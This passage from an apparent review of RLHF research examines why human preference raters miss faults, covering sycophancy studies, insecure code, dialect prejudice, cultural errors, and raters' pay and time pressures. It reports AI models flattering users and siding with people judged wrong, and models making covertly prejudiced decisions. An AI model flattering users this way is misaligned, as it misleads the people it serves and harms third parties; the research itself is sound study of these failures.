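The measurements are also noisy. The grader matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of test items, but it agreed much less with other AI graders. When three AI models judged which answer in each pair was more agreeable, or whether neither was, any two gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time. All three found positive gaps in every dataset. Random grading errors would make the preference look smaller than it is, as unreliable marks probably did for factual errors in Hosking's study.

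The figure for Community Alignment is low overall, but it varies by type of claim. Among its American raters, the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims (375 comparisons) and −14.2 for contested beliefs that users held about themselves.

Raters could also cause sycophancy without liking it at all, a possibility that Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise. Suppose users are right in 90% of pairs, and raters then choose the agreeing answer 65% of the time. In the other 10%, users are wrong and raters choose the agreeing answer only 45% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the agreeing answer wins 63% of comparisons:

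0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.63

A reward model that can detect agreement but not whether the user is right will learn to add about 0.53 to the reward of any answer that agrees. That includes answers that agree with the cook who thinks water boils hotter on a mountain, even though the raters leaned against agreeing with mistaken users. Agreement is probably easier to detect than truth, just as length is easier to detect than a good explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these choices, so they couldn't test whether this happens. They found that AI judges can create a similar pressure when their rubrics reward supportiveness or social harmony.

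### People judging advice about their own lives

A rater could in principle look up the answer to a factual question, but many people ask chatbots for advice about arguments with friends or partners. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge that advice. It first showed that the advice is often sycophantic. In disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, 11 AI models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

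In one experiment, 804 people read such a dispute and imagined they had posted it. They then read an AI response that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the forum that the poster was in the wrong. In another experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, people rated the response and the conflict on seven-point scales.

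| Effect of the sycophantic AI on average ratings | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Its responses were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view, which may be why people who had used it were less inclined to apologise or make amends.

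Cheng and colleagues published a longer version in *Science* in March 2026. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people and again finds that a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility.

The higher quality ratings are a problem for any company that trains on user feedback. People gave them before they could see the consequences, and the friend who never got an apology didn't rate the answers. Cheng and colleagues warn that such feedback can push developers toward sycophancy. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was already a prominent example.

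However, nobody had told these people to count flattery against a response, so strictly speaking they did not miss a fault. In the experiment with real conflicts, nobody had established who was in the wrong. The researchers asked for ambiguous situations, and some participants may have deserved the AI's support.

The experiment with imagined conflicts also can't separate a liking for support from a dislike of criticism, because the alternative to the sycophantic response told people they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that affirming and challenging people may have separate effects, and uses a neutral AI for comparison.

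Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy first and disagree respectfully where appropriate, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. About 200 people each discussed public issues, such as the four-day working week, with one version, and another 198 got feedback on emails they had written.

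People found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. On a separate test, the ordinary version agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one.

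Like the figures for wrongly challenging the user, this suggests that people may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra flattery. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest liking for flattery. Their participants also saw only one version each, whereas preference raters see two answers together, which may make flattery more obvious or more tempting.

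The accuracy-first version resisted pressure far better. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, it was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. This resistance did not make the people who used it more satisfied, and they probably had no way of knowing about it. The finished emails were of similar quality whichever version people used.

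### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues, who proved conditions under which biased ratings make a trained model more sycophantic, suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may choose the answer that seems kinder to the user, even if they think the user is wrong. They may also choose the answer that matches their own beliefs, which favours sycophancy when they share the user's mistake.

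Raters may favor answers that agree with the user out of kindness, whoever the user is, or because they share the user's belief. The person who wrote a mistaken prompt almost always believes the mistake, so if raters' own beliefs matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

Suppose one person in five holds a certain misconception, and people who hold it choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Independent raters will choose the sycophantic answer 40% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), and the reward model will learn to penalize it. If the only raters are the people who wrote the prompts, and they hold the misconception, they will choose the sycophantic answer 80% of the time and the reward model will learn to favour it strongly.

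Sharma and colleagues similarly expected the independent raters they used for the misconceptions in their study to give more reliable feedback. But they didn't compare these raters with people who held the misconceptions.

The preference datasets allow an indirect comparison. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF raters as crowdworkers who chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. If the conjecture is right, Chatbot Arena's voters should favour agreement more. They do for invalid moral claims (+23.4, against +3.4 in HH-RLHF). But over all claims the gap is slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, and for invalid claims from users open to criticism it is −3.5 there and +6.7 in HH-RLHF. The datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, so none of these differences can be attributed to who wrote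 the prompt.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues count mildly against the conjecture. Sycophancy raised quality ratings by 9% whether people were judging advice about their own conflict or an imagined one. On the seven-point scale, the estimated effect was 0.46 points for people's own conflicts and 0.64 for imagined ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But participants in the experiment with imagined conflicts had to imagine themselves in the poster's position, which may have made them behave more like authors than like independent raters. They also read a single response, while the people with real conflicts had a whole conversation.

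In another experiment with invented conflicts, people liked agreement only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) asked people to rate replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. They rated critical replies the least warm and supportive but balanced replies the warmest. In most conditions, they rated openly flattering replies less warm than the balanced ones. This would fit the conjecture if people involved in a real conflict enjoyed such flattery more, but the experiment did not include any such people.

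None of these studies tested the conjecture directly by having both the prompt's writer and an independent rater judge the same two answers.

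## Which harms are too subtle for raters to notice?

Almost any rater can spot a racial slur or instructions for making a bomb. Subtler harms can also be in the answer itself, but people recognise them only if they know the context, have specialist knowledge or belong to the group affected. Other subtle harms fall on people the rater never meets. For example, advice that flatters one side of a quarrel can hurt the other side.

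Raters miss some subtle harms. Programmers who compared code for security usually saw no difference between a vulnerable program and a repaired one, and native speakers overlooked cultural errors but agreed they were errors once they were marked. When raters judged dismissive replies to someone in distress, they may have disagreed with the experts rather than missed the harm. Raters may never have been shown examples of prejudice against a dialect.

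### Why rare harms carry so little weight

A reward model learns from all its preference pairs, so a harm that appears in few of them has little influence. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, and in 100 of them one answer contains a certain harm and the other doesn't. As in the earlier example, one rater in ten notices the harm and the rest choose at random, so the harmless answer wins about 55 of the 100 comparisons. If no rater noticed the harm, the harmless answer would still win 55 or more about 18% of the time, so these pairs give the reward model almost no evidence against the harm.

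Even if every rater noticed the harm, the developer might not find out whether the reward model had learned to penalize it. If 100 of 100,000 test pairs involved the harm, going from guessing on those 100 to getting them all right would raise overall pairwise accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

Developers can collect extra examples of a harm, as they do for abuse and dangerous instructions, but only if someone has thought of that harm first.

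### Insecure code

In the most direct test of raters, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 18 software developers compare 207 pairs of short Python programs for security (*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*). One program in each pair had a vulnerability that an automated analyser had flagged. The other was a version that GPT-4o had repaired and the analyser had passed. Three developers judged each pair, each taking about nine minutes, and the majority verdict counted.

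The developers judged 73.9% of the pairs "equally secure". Liu and colleagues counted each tie as half right, which gave the developers a score of 59.7%. Those percentages correspond to about 47 pairs in which they chose the secure program, about 7 in which they chose the vulnerable one, and 153 in which they saw no difference. They were usually right when they saw a difference, so the main problem was that they didn't notice the vulnerability. Yet they always described their confidence as high or very high.

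The gold label comes from an analyser, which may flag things that hardly matter in a short program, so some of the ties may have been reasonable. But several AI models of the time picked the secure program in more than 95% of pairs, though this may be partly because they recognised what a GPT-4o repair looks like.

Ordinary preference rating would probably do worse, because it rarely asks specifically about security. If raters had to choose and picked at random whenever they saw no difference, they would choose the secure program 59.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.39. If the vulnerable program was also shorter or easier to read, many raters might choose it for that reason, and the reward model could learn to favour it.

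People also overlook security holes in their own code. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Most developers in a newer experiment were too confident, though the experiment did not find that the assistant made them more confident. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let an application read a user's Gmail account with permission. The developers knew security would count. None of the programs the researchers checked for security was fully secure. For example,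 every developer left out the check that a server's certificate matches its name, which lets an attacker pose as the server.

After each task, the developers rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 11 of 88 answers, though some of the others may have been neutral.

On the harder task, Copilot raised the share of developers with working code from 45% to 91%, but it did not significantly improve security on either task. A user who clicks thumbs-up because the program runs would reward the visible improvement without penalizing the security hole.

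### Prejudice against a dialect

Human feedback seems to have removed open racial prejudice from some older models while leaving a hidden form in place. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, 2024) measured the hidden form by giving models short texts in African American English or standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its standard counterpart began "I am so happy". The models then predicted which adjectives, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", described the speaker. These prompts did not mention race. To measure overt stereotypes, the researchers asked the models explicitly about African Americans.

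The study compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with RLHF. The table shows how favourable each model's strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Stereotype | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt stereotypes became significantly more positive, while the change in the covert ones could easily be due to chance. But each average comes from only nine wordings of the prompt, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in the covert ones. The two models also differ in ways other than human feedback.

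Covert stereotypes also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, models convicted the defendant 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, models imposed the death penalty 27.7% of the time with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Most of these models had never been trained on human feedback, so raters can't have introduced the prejudice and at most failed to remove it.

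Hofmann and colleagues suggest that this happened because people generally know about overt racism but not covert racism. They add that common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. They did not test whether raters could see the prejudice, but even an expert would miss it in the usual rating task, because raters compare two answers to one prompt and unequal treatment shows up only when the same request is made in both dialects.

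Reward models are also less accurate on African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used rules to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 preference pairs from a public benchmark into the dialect. On average, the 17 reward models tested gave the higher score to the preferred answer 4 percentage points less often after translation, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one pair, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly favoured the refusal in standard English but favoured the answer that gave the PIN away in the translated version.

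When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models scored a reply in standard English above the same reply in the dialect. This isn't clearly a fault, because Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

The translations may also have sounded odd, which a reward model might reasonably mark down. Reviewers gave one part of the translation method only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On texts that people had written, mostly social media posts, six reward models significantly favoured standard English and nine favoured the dialect. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem, though odd translations could have contributed to it too. Mire and colleagues think the drop may be partly due to how little African American English appears in preference datasets,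 which would mean that raters rarely saw the dialect rather than that they misjudged it.

### Cultural errors

A story set in Indonesia describes the scent of jasmine as a sign of peace. Many Indonesian readers would find this strange, because they associate a strong smell of jasmine with death and spirits. *JuICE* (2026) collected errors like this, along with language mistakes, from 1,050 AI answers that gave stories, ideas and practical advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.

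Two native speakers and two AI judges independently marked and explained errors in each answer. Each native speaker then checked the errors marked by the other native speaker and by the AI judges. An error entered the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed. The table gives the range over seven combinations of country and language.

| Who marked the error | Errors marked per answer | Share that native speakers accepted |
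|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 1.0–3.5 | 64–87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6–9.5 | 84–91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.7–6.6 | 86–93% |

The native speakers often agreed with an AI judge about errors they had not marked themselves. In the Bengali answers, for example, they marked an average of 2.9 errors and Gemini marked 9.5, and they accepted about 91% of Gemini's. This suggests that they had missed these errors, though some may have accepted a plausible explanation.

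Native speakers disagreed more with each other, rejecting between 13% and 36% of the errors that the other had found, even though they were looking at the same marked passages. AI judges more often marked plain language mistakes and wrong facts, which are easier to confirm, so this difference doesn't show that they were better at spotting cultural errors. Subtler problems, such as connotation or an unnatural tone, made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT-5.1.

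*JuICE* then tested newer AI judges on the finished dataset. None found more than 48% of the errors that people had marked. They did worst when an answer left out essential cultural context, for example by omitting Catholicism and Confucianism from a list of Indonesia's minority religions. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of such omissions, perhaps because an omission leaves no wrong word to notice.

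The dataset surely misses some errors that neither people nor AI judges noticed. Most of the 44 native speakers came from universities, and older or less educated people might have marked different errors.

### Dismissive replies to people in distress

Emotional conversations can't be checked with an analyser or answer key, so *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with communication experts. It used 200 conversations in which one side described a personal problem and a person, not an AI, offered support. Raters of AI answers have to make the same kind of judgment.

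In one reply, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the partner's trouble as something everyone goes through. Four crowdworkers each read it differently: as validating the partner's emotions, encouraging them to say more, showing understanding, or being dismissive.

In 50 of the 200 conversations, people practised giving support to a simulated partner. When experts identified a reply as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in it 48% of the time. Experts never disagreed with each other in this way. Across all 200 conversations, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 questions.

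The 48% is easy to misread, because it counts a conversation if even one crowdworker differed from the experts. A typical conversation had three crowdworkers. If they judged independently, each would need to see validation or understanding only about 20% of the time to produce that figure:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

A majority of the crowdworkers may therefore have avoided this mistake in most of these conversations.

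Crowdworkers may not be wrong when they judge dismissive replies differently from experts. The experts agreed with each other only moderately about which replies were dismissive, with scores between 0.35 and 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In a different set of conversations, the people who had asked for support rated the replies, and on six of nine questions their ratings were closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'. Kumar and colleagues caution that both the support seekers and the crowdworkers may have been generous in their ratings.

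The crowdworkers read the same words as the experts, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers gave the supporter credit for meaning well. This looks more like a difference in judgment than a failure to notice. Whether they missed a fault depends on whether their task is to apply the experts' criteria or to predict how the person in distress would feel.

### When groups of raters disagree about safety

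Groups of raters also differ in what they consider unsafe. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) examined ratings of AI-generated images by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one demographic group and five from everyone else. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men for each type of harm, and they flagged most of the images that men did. South Asian, Latino and Black raters flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that other groups had marked safe.

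Many researchers now treat disagreement between raters as information about the content and the people judging it, as does *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). The case for doing so is strongest when only members of the affected group can recognise a harm. Suppose they make up 10% of raters and always notice it, while nobody else does. A random panel of five includes at least one of them 41% of the time, but they form a majority less than 1% of the time. If the developer records only the majority vote, the harm will almost never appear in the data.

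*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) warns that a reward model trained on the crowd's collective judgment may not capture every group's preferences. It recommends studying the groups' differences before training, checking whether they reflect distinct views of safety, and then giving those views suitable weight.

Demographic groups are only a rough guide to who will notice a harm. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, earlier studies found that people's moral values or individual rating habits predict their safety ratings better than demographics do. But these values and habits are expensive to measure, so demographics can still be a useful substitute.

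A group that flags more content is not necessarily better at detecting harm, since its members may just have a lower threshold for what counts as harmful. Some of the disagreement is also error, as the inconsistent harm ratings showed. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which has more than 2.5 million safety ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations, acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from careless rating and badly designed tasks.

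The second stage of *JuICE* offers one way to distinguish overlooked harms from differences in values. If raters marked an image safe but agreed with another group's objection once they saw it, they had probably overlooked the harm. If they understood the objection and still considered the image safe, the groups would differ in their values, and the developer would have to decide whose judgment to train on.

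## How far do pay, time limits and the rating screen explain what is missed?

Pay, time limits and the rating screen probably explain some missed faults, but the evidence is much stronger for the screen than for the other two. Experiments show that people tend to adopt an AI suggestion they see before judging, and that they let more errors pass when reporting them takes extra work. Bonuses for accuracy have had mixed results. Most of what outsiders know about time limits comes from raters' accounts.

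### What a careful check costs the rater

A rater who earns a fixed sum per item loses income by checking claims. Suppose the job pays $1.25 for each preference pair and a pair usually takes five minutes, or $15 an hour. If one answer makes a claim about tax law that would take eight more minutes to verify, a rater who checks it gives up the $2.00 they could have earned on other pairs in that time. A rater who spent the extra eight minutes on every pair would earn $5.77 an hour.

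The employer can make up for this by paying a bonus for each error found. If one pair in five contains an error that only the longer check would reveal, the rater gives up $10 in income for each error found, so the bonus would have to be at least $10, or eight times the pay for one pair.

The employer can also penalize mistakes, but it notices few of them. Suppose one pair in twenty is a hidden test with a known answer. A rater who never does the longer check will fail a test about once in 100 pairs (1/20 × 1/5). Doing all 100 checks would cost the rater $200, so the rater saves money by skipping them unless a failed test costs more than that. Hardly anyone would accept a $200 fine, but losing the job could easily cost more. The threat of dismissal might make raters careful, or it might make them hurry if the employer also dismisses people for being slow.

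This arithmetic leaves out the many raters who want to do the job well and will check a doubtful claim even when it lowers their earnings, though they probably won't keep doing so all day.

### Time targets and unpaid minutes

The Communications Workers of America and the organisation TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's 2025 report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short for accurate work.

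A contractor on Google projects told interviewers that she checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. Another said the person in charge of Google's rating projects had warned raters to get their times down or lose the work. A former rater for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described having five minutes to read, grade and comment on something as long as an essay. A man who reviewed YouTube videos for the contractor Telus said his pay for each task stopped at the estimated time, so ten minutes on a five-minute task earned him five minutes' pay. Under that rule, raters on an hourly wage have the same reason to skip checks as raters paid a fixed sum per item.

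About a third of the raters skipped or escalated tasks every week because they had too little time. This avoids careless ratings, but it may leave the longest answers to the raters most willing to rush them.

The survey's respondents said they felt they lacked the time to be accurate, but nobody compared their ratings with gold labels, so the survey doesn't measure missed faults. The union was also campaigning for better conditions, the respondents weren't a random sample, and some of them moderated videos or rated search results instead of comparing AI answers.

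Conditions also differ between jobs. Nieman Lab interviewed an Outlier rater who worked mostly in 30-minute blocks, checked answers against a rubric and earned $17 to $20 an hour on most projects. She found the work an "incredibly helpful" source of income. An AI trainer in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* was paid $15 an hour for 36 hours of work but nothing for 12 hours of training, so his real wage was $11.25 an hour. He also earned a lower rate if he worked longer than the company expected.

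The company that trains on the ratings may not be the one that sets these terms. After a complaint over pay in 2025, a Google spokesperson said that Hitachi employed the workers and was responsible for their conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers (Fortune, 2025). But an audit of working conditions wouldn't necessarily show how a five-minute target affects the ratings.

### Raters who don't do the rating

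Some raters use a chatbot to do their work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who worked on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for this. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of the people Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches, but it is unknown how many it doesn't catch.

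Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. If one rater in ten chose at random, an answer that the others pick 75% of the time would win 72.5% of comparisons, and its reward advantage under the Bradley–Terry formula would fall from 1.10 to 0.97. If that rater instead reversed every choice, the advantage would fall to 0.85. Either way, the reward model would learn all of the other raters' preferences more weakly, but it wouldn't learn to give errors higher scores.

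A rater who hurries may do more harm than one who chooses at random. Someone who skims can still see which answer is longer, tidier or more confident, and choosing on that basis pushes the reward model toward those traits without teaching it to penalize errors. Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot could also push the reward model in one direction, because they would all miss whatever the chatbot misses.

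Fraud checks can also hinder honest raters, who can't learn which fault they missed if they don't know why a judgment was rejected. An internal document that Cox obtained instructed reviewers to look for suspicious patterns in contractors' work, such as very fast work, but not to reveal what had made them suspicious, because cheats would learn to hide it. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk told the Communications Workers of America that the platform keeps its reasons for suspensions vague to keep out scammers. Only 14% of respondents to the union's survey found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear.

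### Test questions and bonuses

Employers often mix hidden test questions with known answers into the work, and raters who get too many wrong may lose access to the job. The tests catch people who choose at random, but they can't measure how well raters catch faults that the tests leave out. Because employers need to be sure of the right answers, they tend to choose obvious cases. A rater who spots every gross error but hardly any subtle ones will therefore score very well on the tests.

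One rater in the union's survey said Telus tested him every week but had trained him only for routine tasks, not for the complicated ones he also received. Another worker had to reach 97% accuracy with instructions that didn't cover the range of AI answers she rated.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people in the United States. Participants checked ten suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports, and could accept or correct each one. The experiment also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether participants had to do extra work when they flagged an error.

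The earlier research that Beck and colleagues summarise is also mixed. Some studies found that performance pay made people more engaged, while others found no effect. Higher fixed pay didn't consistently improve label quality either. One plausible reason is that people who are paid more may try harder but still not realise anything is wrong. A bonus may also be too small, as in the example where finding one error cost $10 in lost income.

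The extra work had a clearer effect: people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure to flag an error. A rating screen that requires a written explanation only when the rater marks an answer down could have the same effect, since raters could move on fastest by letting the answer pass.

People's attitudes toward AI predicted their performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. Sceptics found errors more reliably, and people who favoured automation relied too much on the AI's suggestions. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as reading more carefully in general.

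### Why pay for agreement can reward shared mistakes

Gold labels are expensive, so an employer might instead pay raters for agreeing with each other. This works if most raters catch the fault, but if most miss it, the raters who catch it earn less.

Paying raters to agree can discourage them from reporting errors that most raters miss. If raters get a 50-cent bonus for giving the same verdict as another rater chosen at random, and 70% of raters miss an error, a rater who reports it will match 30% of the time and earn 15 cents on average, compared with 35 cents for staying silent. Raters who learn this will stop reporting such errors, which further increases the reward for silence. The employer would see agreement rise even though raters were reporting fewer errors. Majority voting is unreliable because it relies on the same misleading sign.

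Paying raters to agree with careful experts is safer than paying them to agree with each other, because they can then raise their pay by copying the experts' oversights but not each other's. But reviewers aren't always better informed than the people they review. A former Outlier worker with business expertise told the Communications Workers of America that a reviewer without it had marked down his work. Managers advised workers in this position to raise their average by doing more good tasks rather than appeal. None of this shows how often companies pay for agreement, and the loss of accuracy in the example follows from its assumptions, not from an experiment on preference raters.

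### Seeing an AI suggestion first

Agreement can also rise because everyone has seen the same suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotes from community discussions, choosing from themes such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotes. Some saw only the quote. Others also saw GPT-4's suggested labels, shown as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

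| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |

A note saying the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent this. People who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but worked no faster.

The hidden test questions did not reveal the change. People got 11.6% of them wrong, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The researchers had chosen questions on which at least 13 out of 15 people agreed. Such questions can identify someone who hasn't understood the task, but they left little room for a suggestion to change the answer.

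The themes are matters of interpretation, and GPT-4's labels may sometimes have been better than people's own, so the experiment shows that suggestions change people's judgments, not that they cause mistakes. That change is still a problem for measurement. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4's labels against those of people who had worked alone, the labels scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same labels scored 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

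Preference raters are not supposed to see a suggested verdict, but they might ask a chatbot for one or work on a screen that displays an AI critique. If the AI misses the error about boiling water, raters who would have caught it on their own could let it pass. A correct critique could help raters catch an error they would have missed. We can't tell from Schroeder's experiment which would happen more often in preference rating.

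### One answer, two answers or a list of claims

Raters usually compare two whole answers. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tried four ways of rating the same eight short texts, two from each of four language models. They also collected written and spoken comments, which they counted as two more methods.

| Task | Average time |
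|---|---|
| Score each text from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes |
| Say whether each text meets each criterion | 33 minutes |
| Pick the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes |
| Compare texts two at a time | 61 minutes |

GPT-4 came first every time. Luminous Base, a small German model, was second overall when people compared pairs, but Llama 2 was second overall with the other methods. Only five people used each method, so the difference could be chance.

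Comparing pairs was slow because people had to compare every text with every other text, which made 28 comparisons. Each comparison took about two minutes, while scoring a text took over three. Preference raters don't normally see the same answer so many times, so the total times are a poor guide to how long ordinary preference rating takes. But three of the five people who compared pairs called it tedious or exhausting, and the repetition led some to skim. Popp and colleagues didn't count the errors that people overlooked as a result.

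Their interviews also revealed a problem with the instructions. Nearly half of the 20 participants had trouble deciding whether a text was "honest", even though the written definition included correctness. Some thought of honesty as something emotional, and some said they would have to know the writer's intentions. A rater who takes "honest" to mean "sincere" could give an incorrect text high marks because it sounds sincere.

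Giving raters a checklist of specific errors may help. In Hosking's experiment, raters' overall scores matched the errors they had marked more closely when they had a checklist, but this doesn't show that they found more errors.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, went further and used GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims. Their screen prints the less relevant claims in paler grey and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. In the pasta example, the claim that water boils at a higher temperature at altitude would appear on its own line, probably linked to the claim that it boils at a lower temperature. A rater could hardly miss the contradiction, but would still have to know or find out which claim was true.

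The researchers had 160 people compare ten pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, five on the screen with the claims and five on an ordinary one. People picked the "correct" answer 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them, and took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims. The gain in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points when the researchers excluded people who had been completely certain of their choices.

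However, a choice counted as correct if it matched an earlier rater's. If that rater had overlooked an error, someone who caught it with the new screen would have been marked wrong. The experiment therefore shows that splitting answers makes people agree more often with earlier raters, but only suggests that it helps them catch faults. Shi and colleagues had also removed pairs that needed specialist knowledge or differed much in length, and some of the worst missed faults occur in such pairs. The improvement was about 38 choices out of 800, spread over only ten pairs.

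The design prints less relevant claims in grey, which helps people focus but would make it harder to notice a false remark that has little to do with the question. Shi and colleagues also say that a list of claims is a poor way to judge tone, style or coherence.

Position on the screen can also affect choices, as it did in Arena's votes, where the left-hand answer had an advantage. Popp and colleagues shuffled their texts to prevent this, so they didn't measure it. Hosking's raters could look facts up but still missed most of the errors, so access to search was not enough by itself. To learn how much search helps, researchers would have to give it to some raters and not to others.

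Sometimes the instructions tell raters to let a fault pass. Android Authority reported on a change for contractors who rate Google's Gemini, who had previously been told to skip some prompts. According to the Communications Workers of America, they used to skip specialist answers they weren't qualified to judge, but since late 2024 Google has encouraged them to rate the parts they understand. Google defended the change by saying it wants feedback on many aspects of an answer, which is reasonable for style or format. But if the record of a rating doesn't show which parts the rater understood, a reward model will treat praise for a clear layout as praise for the whole answer, even if the answer includes a dangerous dosage.

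### Strain that many raters share

Working conditions could also bias many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress changes how a rater judges answers. They expect stressed raters to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, especially when the prompt is about grief, abuse or loneliness.

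They describe the effect on the recorded preferences with a simple formula:

p = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the probability that raters choose an answer under normal conditions, f is the share of ratings they make under strain, and δ is how much strain changes that probability. If raters make a fifth of their ratings under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, its win rate rises by 3 points. If its win rate was 50% before, the increase gives it a reward advantage of 0.12.

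Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift, because f and δ would stay the same. It might not make the estimate much more precise either. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The formula also applies to haste. Suppose the correct answer wins 65% of comparisons when raters have enough time and 50% when they are rushed. If half of all ratings come from rushed raters, the correct answer wins 57.5% overall, and its reward advantage drops from 0.62 to 0.30.

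These numbers are invented, as are Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's. Their paper contains a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. They cite evidence of strain mainly from content moderators, who view violent and abusive material all day, and acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers.

A proposed study would give AI models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure features such as how soon the answer validates the user's feelings. If the models have absorbed the preferences of strained raters, the comforting style should be strongest on the distressing prompts. A general preference for friendliness should instead make answers warmer on all four kinds of prompt.

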